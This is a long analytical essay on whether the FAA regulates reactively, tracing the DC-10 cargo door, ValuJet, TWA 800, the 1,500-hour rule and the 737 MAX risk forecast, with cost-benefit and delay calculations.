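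Shaffer's letter left out a third bulletin, which McDonnell Douglas had issued on July 3. This bulletin called for a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle down when the latches were not closed. It went out on ordinary white paper, although the bulletin on the viewing port had gone out on blue paper marked "alert", which the industry used for matters of flight safety.

The FAA had meanwhile drafted an airworthiness directive, which would have made the changes compulsory. According to the FAA's own history of the accident, McDonnell Douglas proposed to the administrator that it modify the fleet through a company campaign instead, and he accepted. The agency calls this "unprecedented" for an urgent safety issue of that magnitude. According to Design News, Shaffer settled the matter in a conversation with the president of the company's Douglas division, and the FAA's regional office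 then stepped back. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, a company blog post and a weaker source, identifies the president as Jackson McGowen.

Time, Fielder and, in a slightly different form, Washington Monthly call the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement", though the FAA does not. To explain it, Fielder points to the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. The market had room for only one competitor to the Boeing 747, and a public directive would have drawn attention to the DC-10's problem and helped Lockheed, which was selling a rival. Washington Monthly wrote in 1979 that the FAA feared causing McDonnell Douglas financial hardship. The FAA's account acknowledges that the Windsor failure could have hurt sales. These explanations were all given after the event, and Shaffer's letter to the NTSB does not mention a directive.

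### The Applegate memorandum

Convair, a division of General Dynamics, built the DC-10's cargo doors as a subcontractor. On June 27, 1972, its director of product engineering, Dan Applegate, wrote a memorandum to J. B. Hurt, who managed the company's DC-10 work. He wrote that the safety of the door had been progressively degraded, and that the 1970 test failure would have left an aircraft without control of its tail if it had happened in flight. He called McDonnell Douglas's remedies "Bandaid fixes".

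His main concern was the floor. Even with a perfect door, a bomb or a midair collision could depressurize the hold and collapse the floor. He thought DC-10 cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next twenty years. In the memorandum, as quoted by MiGFlug, he wrote that he "would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane". He wanted Convair to raise the matter with McDonnell Douglas.

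Convair's managers decided not to. Design News reports that they reasoned McDonnell Douglas must already know about the problems. Fielder adds a financial reason. A "reliance clause" in the contract required Convair to raise any disagreement with the design philosophy at the design stage, or pay for changes resulting from a later objection. DC-10s were already leaving the factory, so a complaint in 1972 could have made Convair pay for an expensive refit.

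Hurt and his colleagues were right that McDonnell Douglas knew the facts, since the company had seen the 1970 failure and run the tests after Windsor. But Convair, which built the door, never formally told McDonnell Douglas that the proposed remedies were inadequate. It is impossible to know whether a formal warning would have changed anything, because the NTSB was about to tell the FAA much the same thing with little effect. The memorandum became public only in the lawsuits after the Paris crash.

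### Paris, March 3, 1974

The Turkish Airlines aircraft, registered TC-JAV, came off the production line about three months after the bulletins, and the airline received it three months later. McDonnell Douglas's records listed all three modifications as complete, but the support plate was missing. Somebody had roughly filed an edge of the lock tube but had not finished the work.

*Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), a transcript of the French commission of inquiry's findings, describes other faults in the door. The locking pins were out of adjustment and did not reach far enough. Someone had fitted three shims, one of unknown origin and below aeronautical standards, to the part that worked the warning-light switch. As a result, the light could go out before the door was locked.

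The aircraft landed at Orly on its way from Istanbul to London. A strike at British Airways had stranded many travelers in Paris, and more than 200 of them boarded. They included England rugby supporters going home from a match against France the day before, according to the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. A handler closed the rear cargo door at about 11:35. The latch motor had extended its shaft 277.5 millimeters instead of the full 297, so the latches were not over center. Nobody looked through the viewing port at the pins. The instructions beside the port were in French and English, neither of which the handler could read, and Design News says that nobody had taught him what the port was for.

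Flight 981 took off at about 12:30. Shortly before 12:40, as it climbed through 11,000 or 12,000 feet, the door came off. The copilot said the fuselage had burst. Turkish Airlines had rows of seats where American had a lounge, so the floor was carrying more weight when the air pressure pushed down on it. The floor collapsed, and six passengers, still in their seats, fell out of the aircraft. The falling floor cut all the elevator and stabilizer cables, and the pilots lost control of the tail engine. The nose dropped to 20 degrees below the horizon. Seventy-seven seconds after the door opened, the aircraft hit the forest of Ermenonville at about 430 knots.

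The commission concluded that all these risks had been evident since Windsor, but that "no efficacious corrective action had followed". It recommended that regulators use airworthiness directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

### Was Windsor a handling error?

There is a reasonable case for how the FAA acted in 1972. At Detroit, a man had forced a handle with his knee and a mechanic had passed a crooked vent door. The latch motor had failed for lack of voltage, and a remedy was already available. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the improper engagement of the latches during preparation for flight. Thicker wire would help the latches close, the port would let handlers check the pins, and the plate would keep anyone from forcing the handle. These fixes were cheap and quick, and many airlines made them voluntarily and retrained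 their staff. Fielder, though critical of the design, points out that regulators must balance safety against cost and that it often takes a severe accident to show how much risk society will accept.

But this defense does not address the floor. Even with a perfect handler and a perfect door, the rear hold would still have had no vents, and the cables would still have run above it. The NTSB and Applegate had both made this argument by early July 1972, and the Windsor accident had shown that the danger was real. The FAA's doubt about complete venting was a reason to try partial venting, which the NTSB suggested in its report and again in a letter to the agency in February 1973.

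The NTSB knew about the inspections and the existing safety features when it wrote to the FAA, but it still asked for a redesigned lock, in recommendation A-72-97. By October 25, 1973, McDonnell Douglas had designed one and offered it to airlines in another service bulletin. This "closed loop" mechanism would not let the vent door close until the latches were closed and locked. When the NTSB reviewed the bulletin after the Paris crash, it found that the new mechanism would meet its recommendation. An adequate lock had existed for more than four months before the crash, but the FAA had not required airlines to fit it.

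The evidence from Orly also makes it harder to blame the handler. He said he had closed the door as usual and noticed nothing wrong. The commission tested a door with the same faults as TC-JAV's and found that the vent door closed without excessive force. The FAA's history repeats this finding, but elsewhere suggests that someone did force the handle at Paris. The commission's explanation is more convincing because it rests on a test and agrees with the only witness. Unlike the Detroit handler, the man at Orly probably had no stiff handle or crooked vent door to warn him.

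The FAA is unsure whether a directive would have saved TC-JAV, because the records already showed the support plate as fitted, and an inspector who trusted them would have passed the aircraft. Fielder reports the critics' view that the factory would have taken a legal order more seriously. The answer depends on what the directive would have required. An order to fit the plate might have produced the same false record. If the order had also required venting the floor, the aircraft would have had a second protection, and one paperwork mistake would not have defeated both. The BEA, however, says in an article written fifty years after the crash that corrective measures could have prevented it.

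### What the FAA made compulsory

The FAA sent airlines a directive by telegram within four days of the crash. It required them to modify every DC-10 cargo door immediately under the three bulletins of 1972, except on aircraft that already had the closed-loop lock, and to have a member of the flight crew check each cargo door before every flight. The agency needed no new research to do this, because the bulletins had been available for twenty months.

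On March 22 the NTSB (1974) wrote to the FAA that this was the first mandatory action on the door, and that it still fell short of what the board had asked for in 1972. Its investigators had inspected several newly modified DC-10s and found the pin hard to see through the viewing port, even with a flashlight. The FAA made the closed-loop lock compulsory the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975) was the fourth amendment to the order. A second directive, the FAA's *AD74 12 07* (1974), required clearer markings on the lower cargo doors and new latch-motor wiring on all of them, including the forward and center doors.

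In 1975 the FAA extended the lesson about floors to other manufacturers. Its "floors and doors" directive required the cabin floors of the DC-10, the Lockheed L-1011, the Boeing 747 and the Airbus A300 to survive the sudden opening of a large hole in the fuselage without collapsing. The agency later added a similar requirement to its general design rules. Designers must now assume a hole with an area equal to the fuselage's cross-section multiplied by a set factor, up to 20 square feet, which is about the size of the DC-10's rear cargo door. New rules for outward-opening doors require a way to see the locks directly, a warning to the crew, and a way to prevent unsafe pressurization when a door is not locked. Manufacturers must also show that accidental opening is "extremely improbable".

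Aircraft floors have needed further safety fixes since then. In 2003 the FAA found that insulation blankets on some Boeing 767s could block airflow during a rapid decompression, which could damage the floor and the control cables. It ordered replacements, a change that affected about 739 aircraft worldwide.

The FAA did less about how the controls were routed. The French commission had warned that duplicate controls offer little protection if structural damage in one place could cut them all. The FAA's list of changes after Paris includes no order to move the DC-10's cables, and the agency relied on stronger, better-vented floors to protect them. On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the fragments drained all three hydraulic systems. The pilots steered with the two wing engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 111 people died by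 Fielder's count. The FAA then required a valve to stop such a leak from emptying the system. Lockheed's L-1011, which also had a tail engine, already had such a valve and a fourth hydraulic system.

### United 811 and the wrong lesson

On February 24, 1989, United Airlines Flight 811, a Boeing 747, was climbing past 22,000 feet after leaving Honolulu when its forward cargo door tore off. The door took a section of the cabin wall with it, and nine passengers were swept out and lost at sea. The pilots shut down both engines on the right wing and landed at Honolulu with the other 346 people aboard.

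The 747's door had different machinery but a similar weakness. A motor rotated eight steel latches around pins on the sill. The handler then pulled a handle that moved an aluminum lock across the mouth of each latch. Boeing designed these locks to let the handler feel whether the latches were in position, not to resist the motor, because a switch was supposed to cut the motor's power once the handle was closed. On Flight 811's aircraft, a faulty switch or faulty wiring probably let the motor run again before takeoff. The steel latches bent the aluminum locks and turned almost fully open.

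There was a clear precursor on March 10, 1987, when a Pan Am 747 out of London could not hold its cabin pressure above about 20,000 feet and turned back. Mechanics found the forward cargo door open an inch and a half at the bottom, with its handle closed, its cockpit warning light off and its locks bent. Investigators concluded that ground staff had probably wound the latches back by hand after locking the door.

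This time the FAA did issue a directive, though only after nearly sixteen months. From July 1988 it required airlines to reinforce the locks with steel but gave them time to do the work. United had scheduled this aircraft for April 1989, two months after the accident. Five weeks after the accident, the FAA brought the deadline forward and told airlines to resume checking the latches through the door's eight viewing ports. The NTSB's final report, *Explosive Decompression* (1992), listed the lack of timely action by Boeing and the FAA as a contributing cause.

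The DC-10 accidents may also have misled the investigators of United 811. The FAA's *United Airlines 811, N4713U* explains that Windsor, Paris and the Pan Am incident had all been attributed to errors by ground staff, so the investigation at first concentrated on human error. In April 1990 the NTSB reported that earlier damage had probably allowed someone to close the door without fully latching it. That autumn a Navy submersible recovered the door in two pieces from a depth of 14,200 feet. The damage showed that the latches had been closed and locked, and that something had then driven them open. In June 1991 a short circuit opened the cargo door of another United 747 on the ground in New York. The NTSB withdrew its original finding and replaced it in March 1992, and the explanation for the Pan Am incident also came into doubt.

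The FAA's page on United 811 says the reforms after Paris had been applied to the 747 before the accident. But its page on Paris says the agency did not review the cargo doors of other types until 1989, after United 811 and the crash three weeks later of an Evergreen DC-9 freighter whose door had opened at takeoff. Both accounts can be true if the 747's floor and certain door parts had been changed, but nobody had checked the whole locking system against the new standard. Either way, fifteen years after Paris, a large airliner was still flying with locks that bent when its latches pushed against them.

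The FAA then reviewed the cargo doors on all airliner types it had certified and ordered many changes. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Directorate Memorandum*, dated March 20, 1992, set the policy for existing aircraft and listed service bulletins already available for Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas doors. According to the memorandum, full redesigns might take longer, but there was no reason to delay directives on the existing bulletins. A second review, begun in 1996, covered doors that companies other than the manufacturers had added or altered.

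## The ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes and the case against reactive regulation

In 1972 the FAA's administrator wrote to the NTSB about the DC-10's cargo door without mentioning the directive his agency had drafted. The FAA was more open in August 1993, when it told the board in writing that it would not require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in the cargo holds of thousands of airliners, partly because they would cost more than they were worth. On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 with neither device in its hold caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. On July 17, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing 230. The two crashes prompted that year's attacks on the "tombstone agency", and the ValuJet case is especially useful because the FAA's reasons for waiting were already on record.

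### A hold designed to smother fires

The DC-9 had a Class D hold, which was sealed and lined with fire-resistant panels so that a fire would use up the oxygen and go out, or at least smolder harmlessly until landing. Regulators therefore required no smoke detector or extinguisher, although they required both in Class C holds. When they created Class D in 1952, cargo holds rarely exceeded 200 cubic feet. By the 1990s some airliners had Class D holds of 1,630 cubic feet, which could contain enough air for a fire to burn through the lining and let in more.

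ValuJet had loaded chemical oxygen generators, which airliners carry above the seats to supply the passengers' masks. When a passenger pulls on a mask, a pin comes out, a spring-loaded hammer strikes a small explosive cap, and a chemical reaction releases oxygen for 12 to 22 minutes while heating the canister to about 500 degrees Fahrenheit. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*, the contractor SabreTech had removed about 144 expired generators from two other ValuJet aircraft. Nearly all of them could still fire. ValuJet's work card required mechanics to fit safety caps, but SabreTech had none to spare, and its mechanics signed for the step anyway. A stock clerk clearing the floor before a customer's visit packed the generators in five boxes and listed the generators as empty on the shipping ticket. ValuJet was not authorized to carry any hazardous materials.

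At least one generator probably went off between loading and takeoff. The NTSB's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* (1997) describes a test in which engineers set off one generator in a stack of boxes around an aircraft tire. The temperature at the ceiling reached 2,000 degrees in about ten minutes. A minute and a half later it passed 3,200 degrees, the most their instruments could measure. The tire burst sixteen minutes into the test. On Flight 592, the pilots' first sign of trouble was a noise, probably a tire bursting, about six minutes after takeoff. Within half a minute, people in the cabin were shouting "fire". The heat melted floor beams above the hold and probably wrecked the flight controls. The aircraft hit the swamp less than four minutes after the noise.

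The board blamed SabreTech for how it had packed and labeled the generators, ValuJet for poor supervision of its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring detection and suppression systems in Class D holds. The NTSB (1997) also found that the flight would "likely not have crashed" if the FAA had followed the board's 1988 advice. This is more plausible for detectors than for extinguishers. Both agencies doubted that an extinguisher could put out a fire fed by oxygen from the generators, though the board thought it would have slowed the fire. With a detector, the crew might have stayed on the ground or turned back to Miami several minutes sooner.

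### The advice the FAA declined

The earlier fires had been severe enough to justify the advice. On August 19, 1980, a Saudi Arabian Airlines Lockheed L-1011 returned to Riyadh with a fire that had probably started in a Class D hold. It landed safely, but the fire spread through the cabin and all 301 people aboard died. *Testimony of Jim Hall, Chairman* (Hall, 1997) is the NTSB's account to Congress of what followed. The board asked the FAA to review such holds. FAA researchers found in 1983 that the linings might not withstand a realistic fire, and in 1986 the agency required tougher linings and smaller holds in new designs. The FAA rejected detectors, although the board had told it that no fire should burn in an aircraft without the crew's knowledge. The board nevertheless settled for less than it wanted and recorded the FAA's response as acceptable.

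On February 3, 1988, hydrogen peroxide leaked from an undeclared, badly packed shipment in the hold of an American Airlines MD-83 and started a fire. The cabin floor grew hot and soft. The aircraft was already approaching Nashville, and all 126 people aboard got out. In October the board recommended detectors and extinguishers for every Class D hold.

The FAA took almost five years to refuse. It argued that detectors would not add significant protection, and that its proposed rule failed an executive order's cost test. The FAA and the department's hazardous-materials agency had also concluded that the chemicals allowed on aircraft were safe if shippers packed, declared and separated them properly. The Nashville shipper had done none of these things. The board replied that the FAA had failed to consider what hazardous cargo, declared or undeclared, could do to a hold's lining.

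The FAA also knew that oxygen generators could start fires. In August 1986 one had started a fire that burned through the cabin floor of a parked American Trans Air DC-10. The agency sent notices that expired after a year, and it did not follow up on them. Generators caused more fires in cargo shipments in 1992, 1993 and 1994.

Thirteen days after the ValuJet crash, the government temporarily banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft, and it later made the ban permanent. By July 1997 the FAA was investigating 14 cases in which people had shipped them by airliner since the crash. A ban works only if the person packing the box knows what is in it, which is a good reason to have fire detectors as well. In February 1998 the FAA required fire detection and suppression systems in the Class D holds of passenger airliners. Airlines asked for five years to comply, and the FAA gave them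 three. The deadline, in March 2001, came more than twelve years after the board's recommendation.

### Pricing a rule

Benefit-cost analysis, the test that the cargo-hold proposal failed in 1993, requires a regulator to put a price on preventing a death. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life and estimate it from what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $27 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $2.7 million to prevent one expected death. That was the Department of Transportation's figure in the late 1990s. Presidents had been adding requirements for this kind of analysis since 1978. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order, which the FAA cited in 1993, required benefits to exceed costs, while Bill Clinton's 1993 order required only that benefits justify them.

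The FAA's *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes* (1998) applied the cost-benefit test to accident data that included ValuJet. The agency counted 19 cargo hold fires worldwide in 224.5 million departures between 1977 and 1996, or 0.085 per million. Of the 1,411 people aboard those aircraft, 523 (37%) died. For a flight carrying 100 people, the expected loss is 0.085 fires per million flights, times 37 deaths, times $2.7 million per death, or about $8.50. The FAA applied its estimates to the actual fleet over its remaining life, discounted future years, and estimated benefits of $230 million and costs of $193 million, including equipment, extra fuel and diversions caused by false alarms.

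All 523 deaths came from three accidents. The Saudi fire killed 301 people, a Gulf Air fire in 1983 killed 112, and ValuJet accounted for the other 110. If the benefit rises and falls with the number of deaths counted, the result depends on which accidents are in the record:

| Accidents in the record | Deaths counted | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 523 | $230m | $193m | +$37m |
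| Saudi and Gulf Air only | 413 | $182m | $193m | −$11m |
| ValuJet only | 110 | $48m | $193m | −$145m |
| None | 0 | $0 | $193m | −$193m |

This calculation is rough, and it does not reconstruct the FAA's 1993 analysis, which used the data of its time. Removing ValuJet's fire and passengers from the other figures as well can raise the second benefit to about $187 million, which is still below the cost. The calculation does show that 110 deaths could turn a rule that failed the cost-benefit test into one that passed, with the same holds, equipment and cost. The crash was evidence that the danger was greater than the earlier record suggested, but the FAA could have obtained that evidence only by waiting.

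The table also shows how much the result depends on judgment. At least one commenter objected to the FAA's use of foreign accidents, and the Gulf Air fire was an arson attack. The FAA answered that the same things could happen in the United States. It added that the rule would be worthwhile even without the foreign deaths because it had benefits the FAA had not given a dollar value, such as protection from the flammable propellants now common in aerosol cans. The result depends just as much on the dollar value assigned to a life. By 2024 the department was using $13.7 million, about two and a half times the old figure after adjusting for inflation. At that value, the rule's benefits would have easily exceeded its costs even without ValuJet.

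### TWA 800 and the twelve-year wait

A crash with many deaths does not guarantee a quick rule, especially when the remedy is expensive. TWA 800 was twelve minutes into a flight from New York to Paris when its center fuel tank exploded. The tank was nearly empty, and air-conditioning units beneath it had warmed the remaining fuel, filling the space above with flammable vapor. In August 2000 the NTSB concluded that a short circuit outside the tank had most likely sent excess voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring, though it could not be certain. The aircraft was 25 years old and had flown 93,303 hours, and the investigation drew attention to aging wires as well as aging metal.

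Manufacturers had long accepted that the vapor in a tank might burn, and had tried to keep out every spark. In December 1996 the board asked the FAA to deal with the vapor too, for example by filling the empty space with nitrogen, a method called inerting. The FAA began with the sparks, and in 2001 it ordered manufacturers to review their tanks for ignition sources. That year an advisory committee of industry and government representatives reported that none of the inerting systems it had studied was worth its cost. FAA researchers kept working, and in May 2002 the agency unveiled a prototype. The prototype used air from the aircraft's engines to produce nitrogen-enriched gas and keep the oxygen in the tank below 12%, according to *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents* (Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues, 2006). The FAA issued its flammability rule in July 2008 and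 gave airlines about nine years to finish refitting their existing aircraft.

Some of that time was useful, because a cheaper system made the rule possible. But center fuel tanks could still explode in the meantime. One had exploded on a Philippine Airlines 737 at Manila in 1990, killing eight people, and another exploded on a Thai Airways 737 parked at Bangkok in March 2001, killing a flight attendant. Both aircraft were on the ground, so few people died, and an analyst counting deaths would have given these explosions little weight.

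### When nobody has died lately

By 2012 the FAA had the opposite problem. No major US airline had crashed in over a decade, and William Voss wrote in *Harsh Truth* (2012) that without American accidents, even commonsense rules could not pass the standard cost-benefit test. Voss was president of the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry-funded body that promotes air safety. He pointed out that a rule must save many lives, valued at $6.4 million each, to offset the cost of even a minor change across the US airline industry. The FAA got around this by making some safety programs voluntary. Voss thought this had worked extremely well, but worried that airlines that adopted the programs would have to compete with airlines that skipped them.

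The cost-benefit test can favor one group over another. When the FAA set new limits on pilots' working hours, it left out cargo pilots because including them could have cost the industry up to $300 million over ten years, Claims Journal reported in October 2012. At the report's figure of $6.2 million per life, the FAA would have needed to show that including cargo pilots would save about 48 people, and a cargo aircraft usually carries two or three.

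A record without accidents is also weaker evidence about risk than it seems. Suppose a fault has caused no crashes in 100 million flights. By a standard approximation called the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three crashes per 100 million flights, at 95% confidence. With ten million flights a year and 100 people on each, that would mean up to 30 deaths a year if nobody survived a crash. If preventing each death is valued at $13.7 million, the benefit of fixing the fault is between nothing and about $410 million a year. An analyst who projects past deaths into the future will estimate no benefit, while one who uses the upper limit could justify almost any rule. A regulator needs other evidence, such as tests, engineering analysis or less serious incidents, to choose sensibly between these estimates.

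Equipment that helps investigators learn is especially hard to justify this way. In 2005 a Cessna Caravan crashed near Moscow with flight recorders aboard, which Russia required and the United States did not. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reported in 2025 that the recorder data showed that the Caravan's published minimum speeds for icy conditions were too low. Investigators of several earlier Caravan crashes had reached incomplete conclusions. In 2013 the NTSB asked the FAA to require recorders on all turbine-powered aircraft. The FAA put the cost at about $180 million and replied that it had "no way of estimating" how many lives the extra data might save. That was true, since nobody can know what an investigation will discover, but the same reasoning would count against almost any spending on learning from crashes.

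### Promotion, pressure and staff

In 1996, critics blamed the FAA's legal duty to promote the industry it regulated more often than they blamed its calculations. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, in *FAA Recommendations*, accused the agency of covering up for the industry, and complained that the transportation secretary and the FAA administrator had gone on television right after the crash to call ValuJet safe. Later that year Congress replaced the duty to "promote" aviation with one to "encourage" it, but said it did not intend to change how the FAA worked. The fuel-tank rule still took until 2008, which suggests that the old wording was not the main cause of delay, though only weakly, because Congress had changed so little else. In 2024 an FAA employee who oversaw Boeing told an NTSB hearing that the agency still had a dual mandate and that the balance was sometimes hard.

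In *Perspective on Airline Safety* (1996), Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, put more of the blame on the politicians and industry critics who wanted less regulation. He argued that the FAA was struggling to oversee new kinds of airline while its critics tried to cut it back. ValuJet had doubled its fleet in a year and relied on dozens of contractors. The FAA inspector responsible for SabreTech in Miami also oversaw 30 other companies and operators. The agency had about 13 people dedicated to hazardous materials, and the roughly 200 security inspectors who helped them spent only 3 or 4 percent of their time on that work. Kettl's argument explains poor inspections better than it explains the FAA's 1993 refusal, which came after years of study.

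Companies also have reasons not to act before a regulator makes them. The National Academies' *Barriers*, a chapter from a 1998 review of how the FAA managed aircraft safety, described airlines that put off expensive modifications because a later rule might force them to redo the work, or because competitors would not bear the same cost. The risk of lawsuits also discourages early action. A company that collects and shares safety data may have to hand them over in court, and a manufacturer that learns of a fault can no longer say it didn't know. A maker that improves its new aircraft may also give lawyers evidence against its old ones. American courts restrict the use of a repair as evidence of fault, but only if the company made the repair after the accident that led to the lawsuit. A rule that binds every company at once removes much of the disadvantage of acting, so even a willing industry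 may wait for one.

### Does the FAA react to crashes?

Two groups of researchers have tested the accusation, though neither test is decisive. Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA*, compared the agency's activity in the twelve months before and after six accidents between 1988 and 1999. Each involved a scheduled US airline and killed at least 100 people. They asked pilots, inspectors, investigators and other experts how much 16 kinds of FAA activity improved safety, and used the average answers as weights. For each period they multiplied the amount of each activity by its weight, added the results and divided by the sum of the weights. Activity rose after all four accidents in the United States and fell after both of those abroad:

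| Accident | Location | Change in FAA activity |
|---|---|---|
| ValuJet 592 | Florida | +267.6% |
| TWA 800 | New York | +45.2% |
| United 232 | Iowa | +29.6% |
| USAir 427 | Pennsylvania | +4.9% |
| American 965 | Colombia | −9.9% |
| Pan Am 103 | Scotland | −11.5% |

Lutte and Bowen concluded that the FAA had earned its nickname. Their figures suggest that it responds to accidents at home, which get more attention from the press and politicians. But they studied only six accidents and had no comparison group of airlines that had not crashed. Inspections also far outnumber rules and fines, so they dominate the scores. Maintenance inspectors made 953 more ramp checks of ValuJet in the year after its crash than in the year before, but the FAA had already begun a special program of ValuJet inspections in February 1996, so not all of this increase was a reaction to the crash. Twelve months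 is also too short a period to measure rulemaking.

A count of inspections after a crash also cannot show whether the FAA had ignored warnings beforehand, which was the charge against it. Anyone would want an agency to inspect an airline more closely after a crash.

Lagos and colleagues asked 14 experts which of 137 events from 1988 to 2003 were milestones, meaning accidents that had led to significant changes in policy, regulation or technology. Six experts replied, naming 26 milestones between them, and the researchers narrowed these to 14. They then traced the laws, hearings, FAA documents and inventions that followed, and concluded that the changes had been reactive. The method made that conclusion nearly inevitable, because the researchers had selected accidents that experts said had led to changes. It also could not show how many accidents changed nothing, or how many improvements were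 made without an accident to prompt them.

All 14 milestones on their list involved deaths, but the number of deaths did not determine the response. The Aloha accident killed one person but led to more hearings and regulatory action than USAir 427, which killed 132. The list also includes ValuJet but omits the Nashville fire of 1988, which had exposed the same weakness in the same class of cargo hold without killing anyone. The contrast between ValuJet and Nashville supports the critics better than the fact that all 14 milestones were fatal.

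### The case for waiting

Airlines and regulators have limited money and staff, so spending on speculative hazards leaves less for known ones. Kettl complained that the FAA's critics were demanding "perfect safety at no cost". Michael Huerta, a former head of the agency, told The Air Current that if safety were an all-or-nothing matter there would be no aviation industry. Precautions can also cause problems. The FAA expected detectors in cargo holds to produce about 44 false fire alarms per million departures, or roughly 500 for every real fire. Langewiesche (1998), a former pilot, argued in *The Lessons of ValuJet 592* that new safeguards can make an already complicated system more dangerous. The oxygen generators in that crash, for example, were safety equipment.

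Crashes can also lead regulators to spend money on the wrong things. The National Academies committee warned that the most publicized accidents often have little to do with the greatest hazards, and that political pressure pushes the FAA to act before anyone knows the cause. Its example was an in-flight explosion (unnamed, but evidently TWA 800) that officials at first took for terrorism. The FAA quickly imposed aggressive new security measures, which raised airlines' costs and worsened service with no measurable gain in safety.

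This is a good argument against acting on guesses, but it does not excuse the 1993 decision. By then the FAA knew of a dozen fires in Class D holds, one of which had killed 301 people, and its own researchers had questioned the linings. The committee wanted regulators to set priorities using data on incidents as well as accidents, so the FAA would have been following its advice if it had given the Nashville fire the weight it deserved.

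### The 1,500-hour rule

Congress can order a rule without a benefit-cost test, and after a crash it often faces pressure to do so. On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, slowed nearly to a stall. The startled captain overrode a system meant to prevent a stall, and the aircraft fell onto a house, killing all 49 people aboard and a man inside it. Investigators faulted the airline's training.

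In 2010 Congress passed a law requiring airline copilots to hold the same certificate as captains, which generally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Until then they had needed about 250. But both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, and the requirement was not among the NTSB's 25 new recommendations. The FAA found that the extra hours would not meaningfully improve safety and would cost airlines a great deal. It had to adopt the rule anyway, because the law would take effect whatever the agency decided. Many airlines have since blamed the rule for a shortage of regional pilots. One critic was Republic Airways, whose chief executive, Bryan Bedford, became head of the FAA in July 2025.

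Pilots' unions and victims' families defend the rule, and can point out that after Colgan no US passenger airliner had an accident that killed more than one person until January 2025. But airlines also adopted new rest rules, better training and more safety monitoring in those years, and the major carriers' good record had begun before 2009. Nobody has been able to separate the effect of the extra hours from these other factors. More experience may well make a copilot better, but the Colgan crash is poor evidence for that.

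The crash was much better evidence for changing how airlines train pilots to recover from a stall. The FAA had started work on new training rules in 1999 and published a proposal shortly before the crash. Afterward it effectively withdrew the proposal to do more work on it, and by 2012 it planned to give airlines until February 2019, ten years after the crash, to comply.

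## The 737 MAX, the Washington collision and UPS Flight 2976: warnings already on file

Most of the delays described so far are decades old. The FAA now has formal methods for forecasting risk and far more flight data than it had in the 1990s, but three recent accidents suggest that such delays continue. Somebody had recorded the hazard before each one. The FAA forecast further crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX fourteen weeks before the second one. Air traffic controllers in Washington asked the agency to move a helicopter route about eleven years before a helicopter on it hit an airliner. Boeing wrote to airlines about broken engine-mount bearings seventeen years before a UPS freighter lost an engine at Louisville.

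### Nineteen weeks between two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The MAX had been in airline service only since 2017. Boeing had equipped it with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

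On November 7, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, FlightGlobal reported. The agency cautioned pilots to review the procedure for an aircraft that pitches nose-down without their command. It did not mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America.

On December 3 the FAA finished estimating how many crashes and deaths would occur if Boeing left the MAX's software as it was. Using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, the agency estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over a service life of 30 years or more, according to The Columbian.

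The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing had not yet written corrected software, so the agency had to either ground the fleet or rely on pilots until the fix was ready. According to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, FAA leaders considered the forecast along with how fast pilots would react and how soon Boeing could change the design. Roll Call (2019) reported that the agency later said it had used the forecast to validate its decision to issue the directive.

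On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people aboard, after MCAS again responded to a false sensor reading. The FAA grounded the type three days later. The public learned of the forecast only that December, when the House transportation committee released it at a hearing.

### The arithmetic of delay

The forecast can be used to estimate the risk of waiting for a fix. Its 15.4 crashes over 30 years average 0.51 a year, or about one every two years. The Ethiopian crash came 97 days, or 0.27 of a year, after the forecast. Multiplying the yearly rate by that time gives about 0.14 expected crashes. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in that time was 1 − e^(−0.14), or about 13%. The forecast also implies about 190 deaths per crash, close to the number killed on the Lion Air flight.

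| Flying time before the fix | Expected crashes | Chance of at least one | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 days | 0.14 | 13% | 26 |
| One year | 0.51 | 40% | 97 |
| Five years | 2.6 | 92% | 487 |
| 30 years | 15.4 | Almost 100% | 2,921 |

All four rows use the same crash rate, but they leave very different impressions. Nobody would accept 15 crashes. A regulator who expects a fix within months might accept a 13% chance of one, especially if grounding the fleet would disrupt airlines worldwide. An ordinary FAA rule can take five years even on schedule, and in that time a fault this dangerous would almost certainly cause another fatal crash.

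All the inputs to this calculation were uncertain. Spreading the risk evenly over the forecast period overstates it for the first winter, because airlines had received only a small part of the fleet that Boeing expected to build. If the MAX flew at a tenth of the forecast's average rate that winter, the chance of a crash in those 97 days was only about 1.4%.

The FAA's estimate was lower because the agency assumed that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If only 90 could, ten times as many crews would fail, and the expected number of crashes would be ten times as high. One reason to doubt this assumption is that pilots would have had to diagnose the fault amid what one lawmaker called "a cacophony" of alarms and alerts. Another is that one of Boeing's own test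 pilots had found a ten-second MCAS scenario "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

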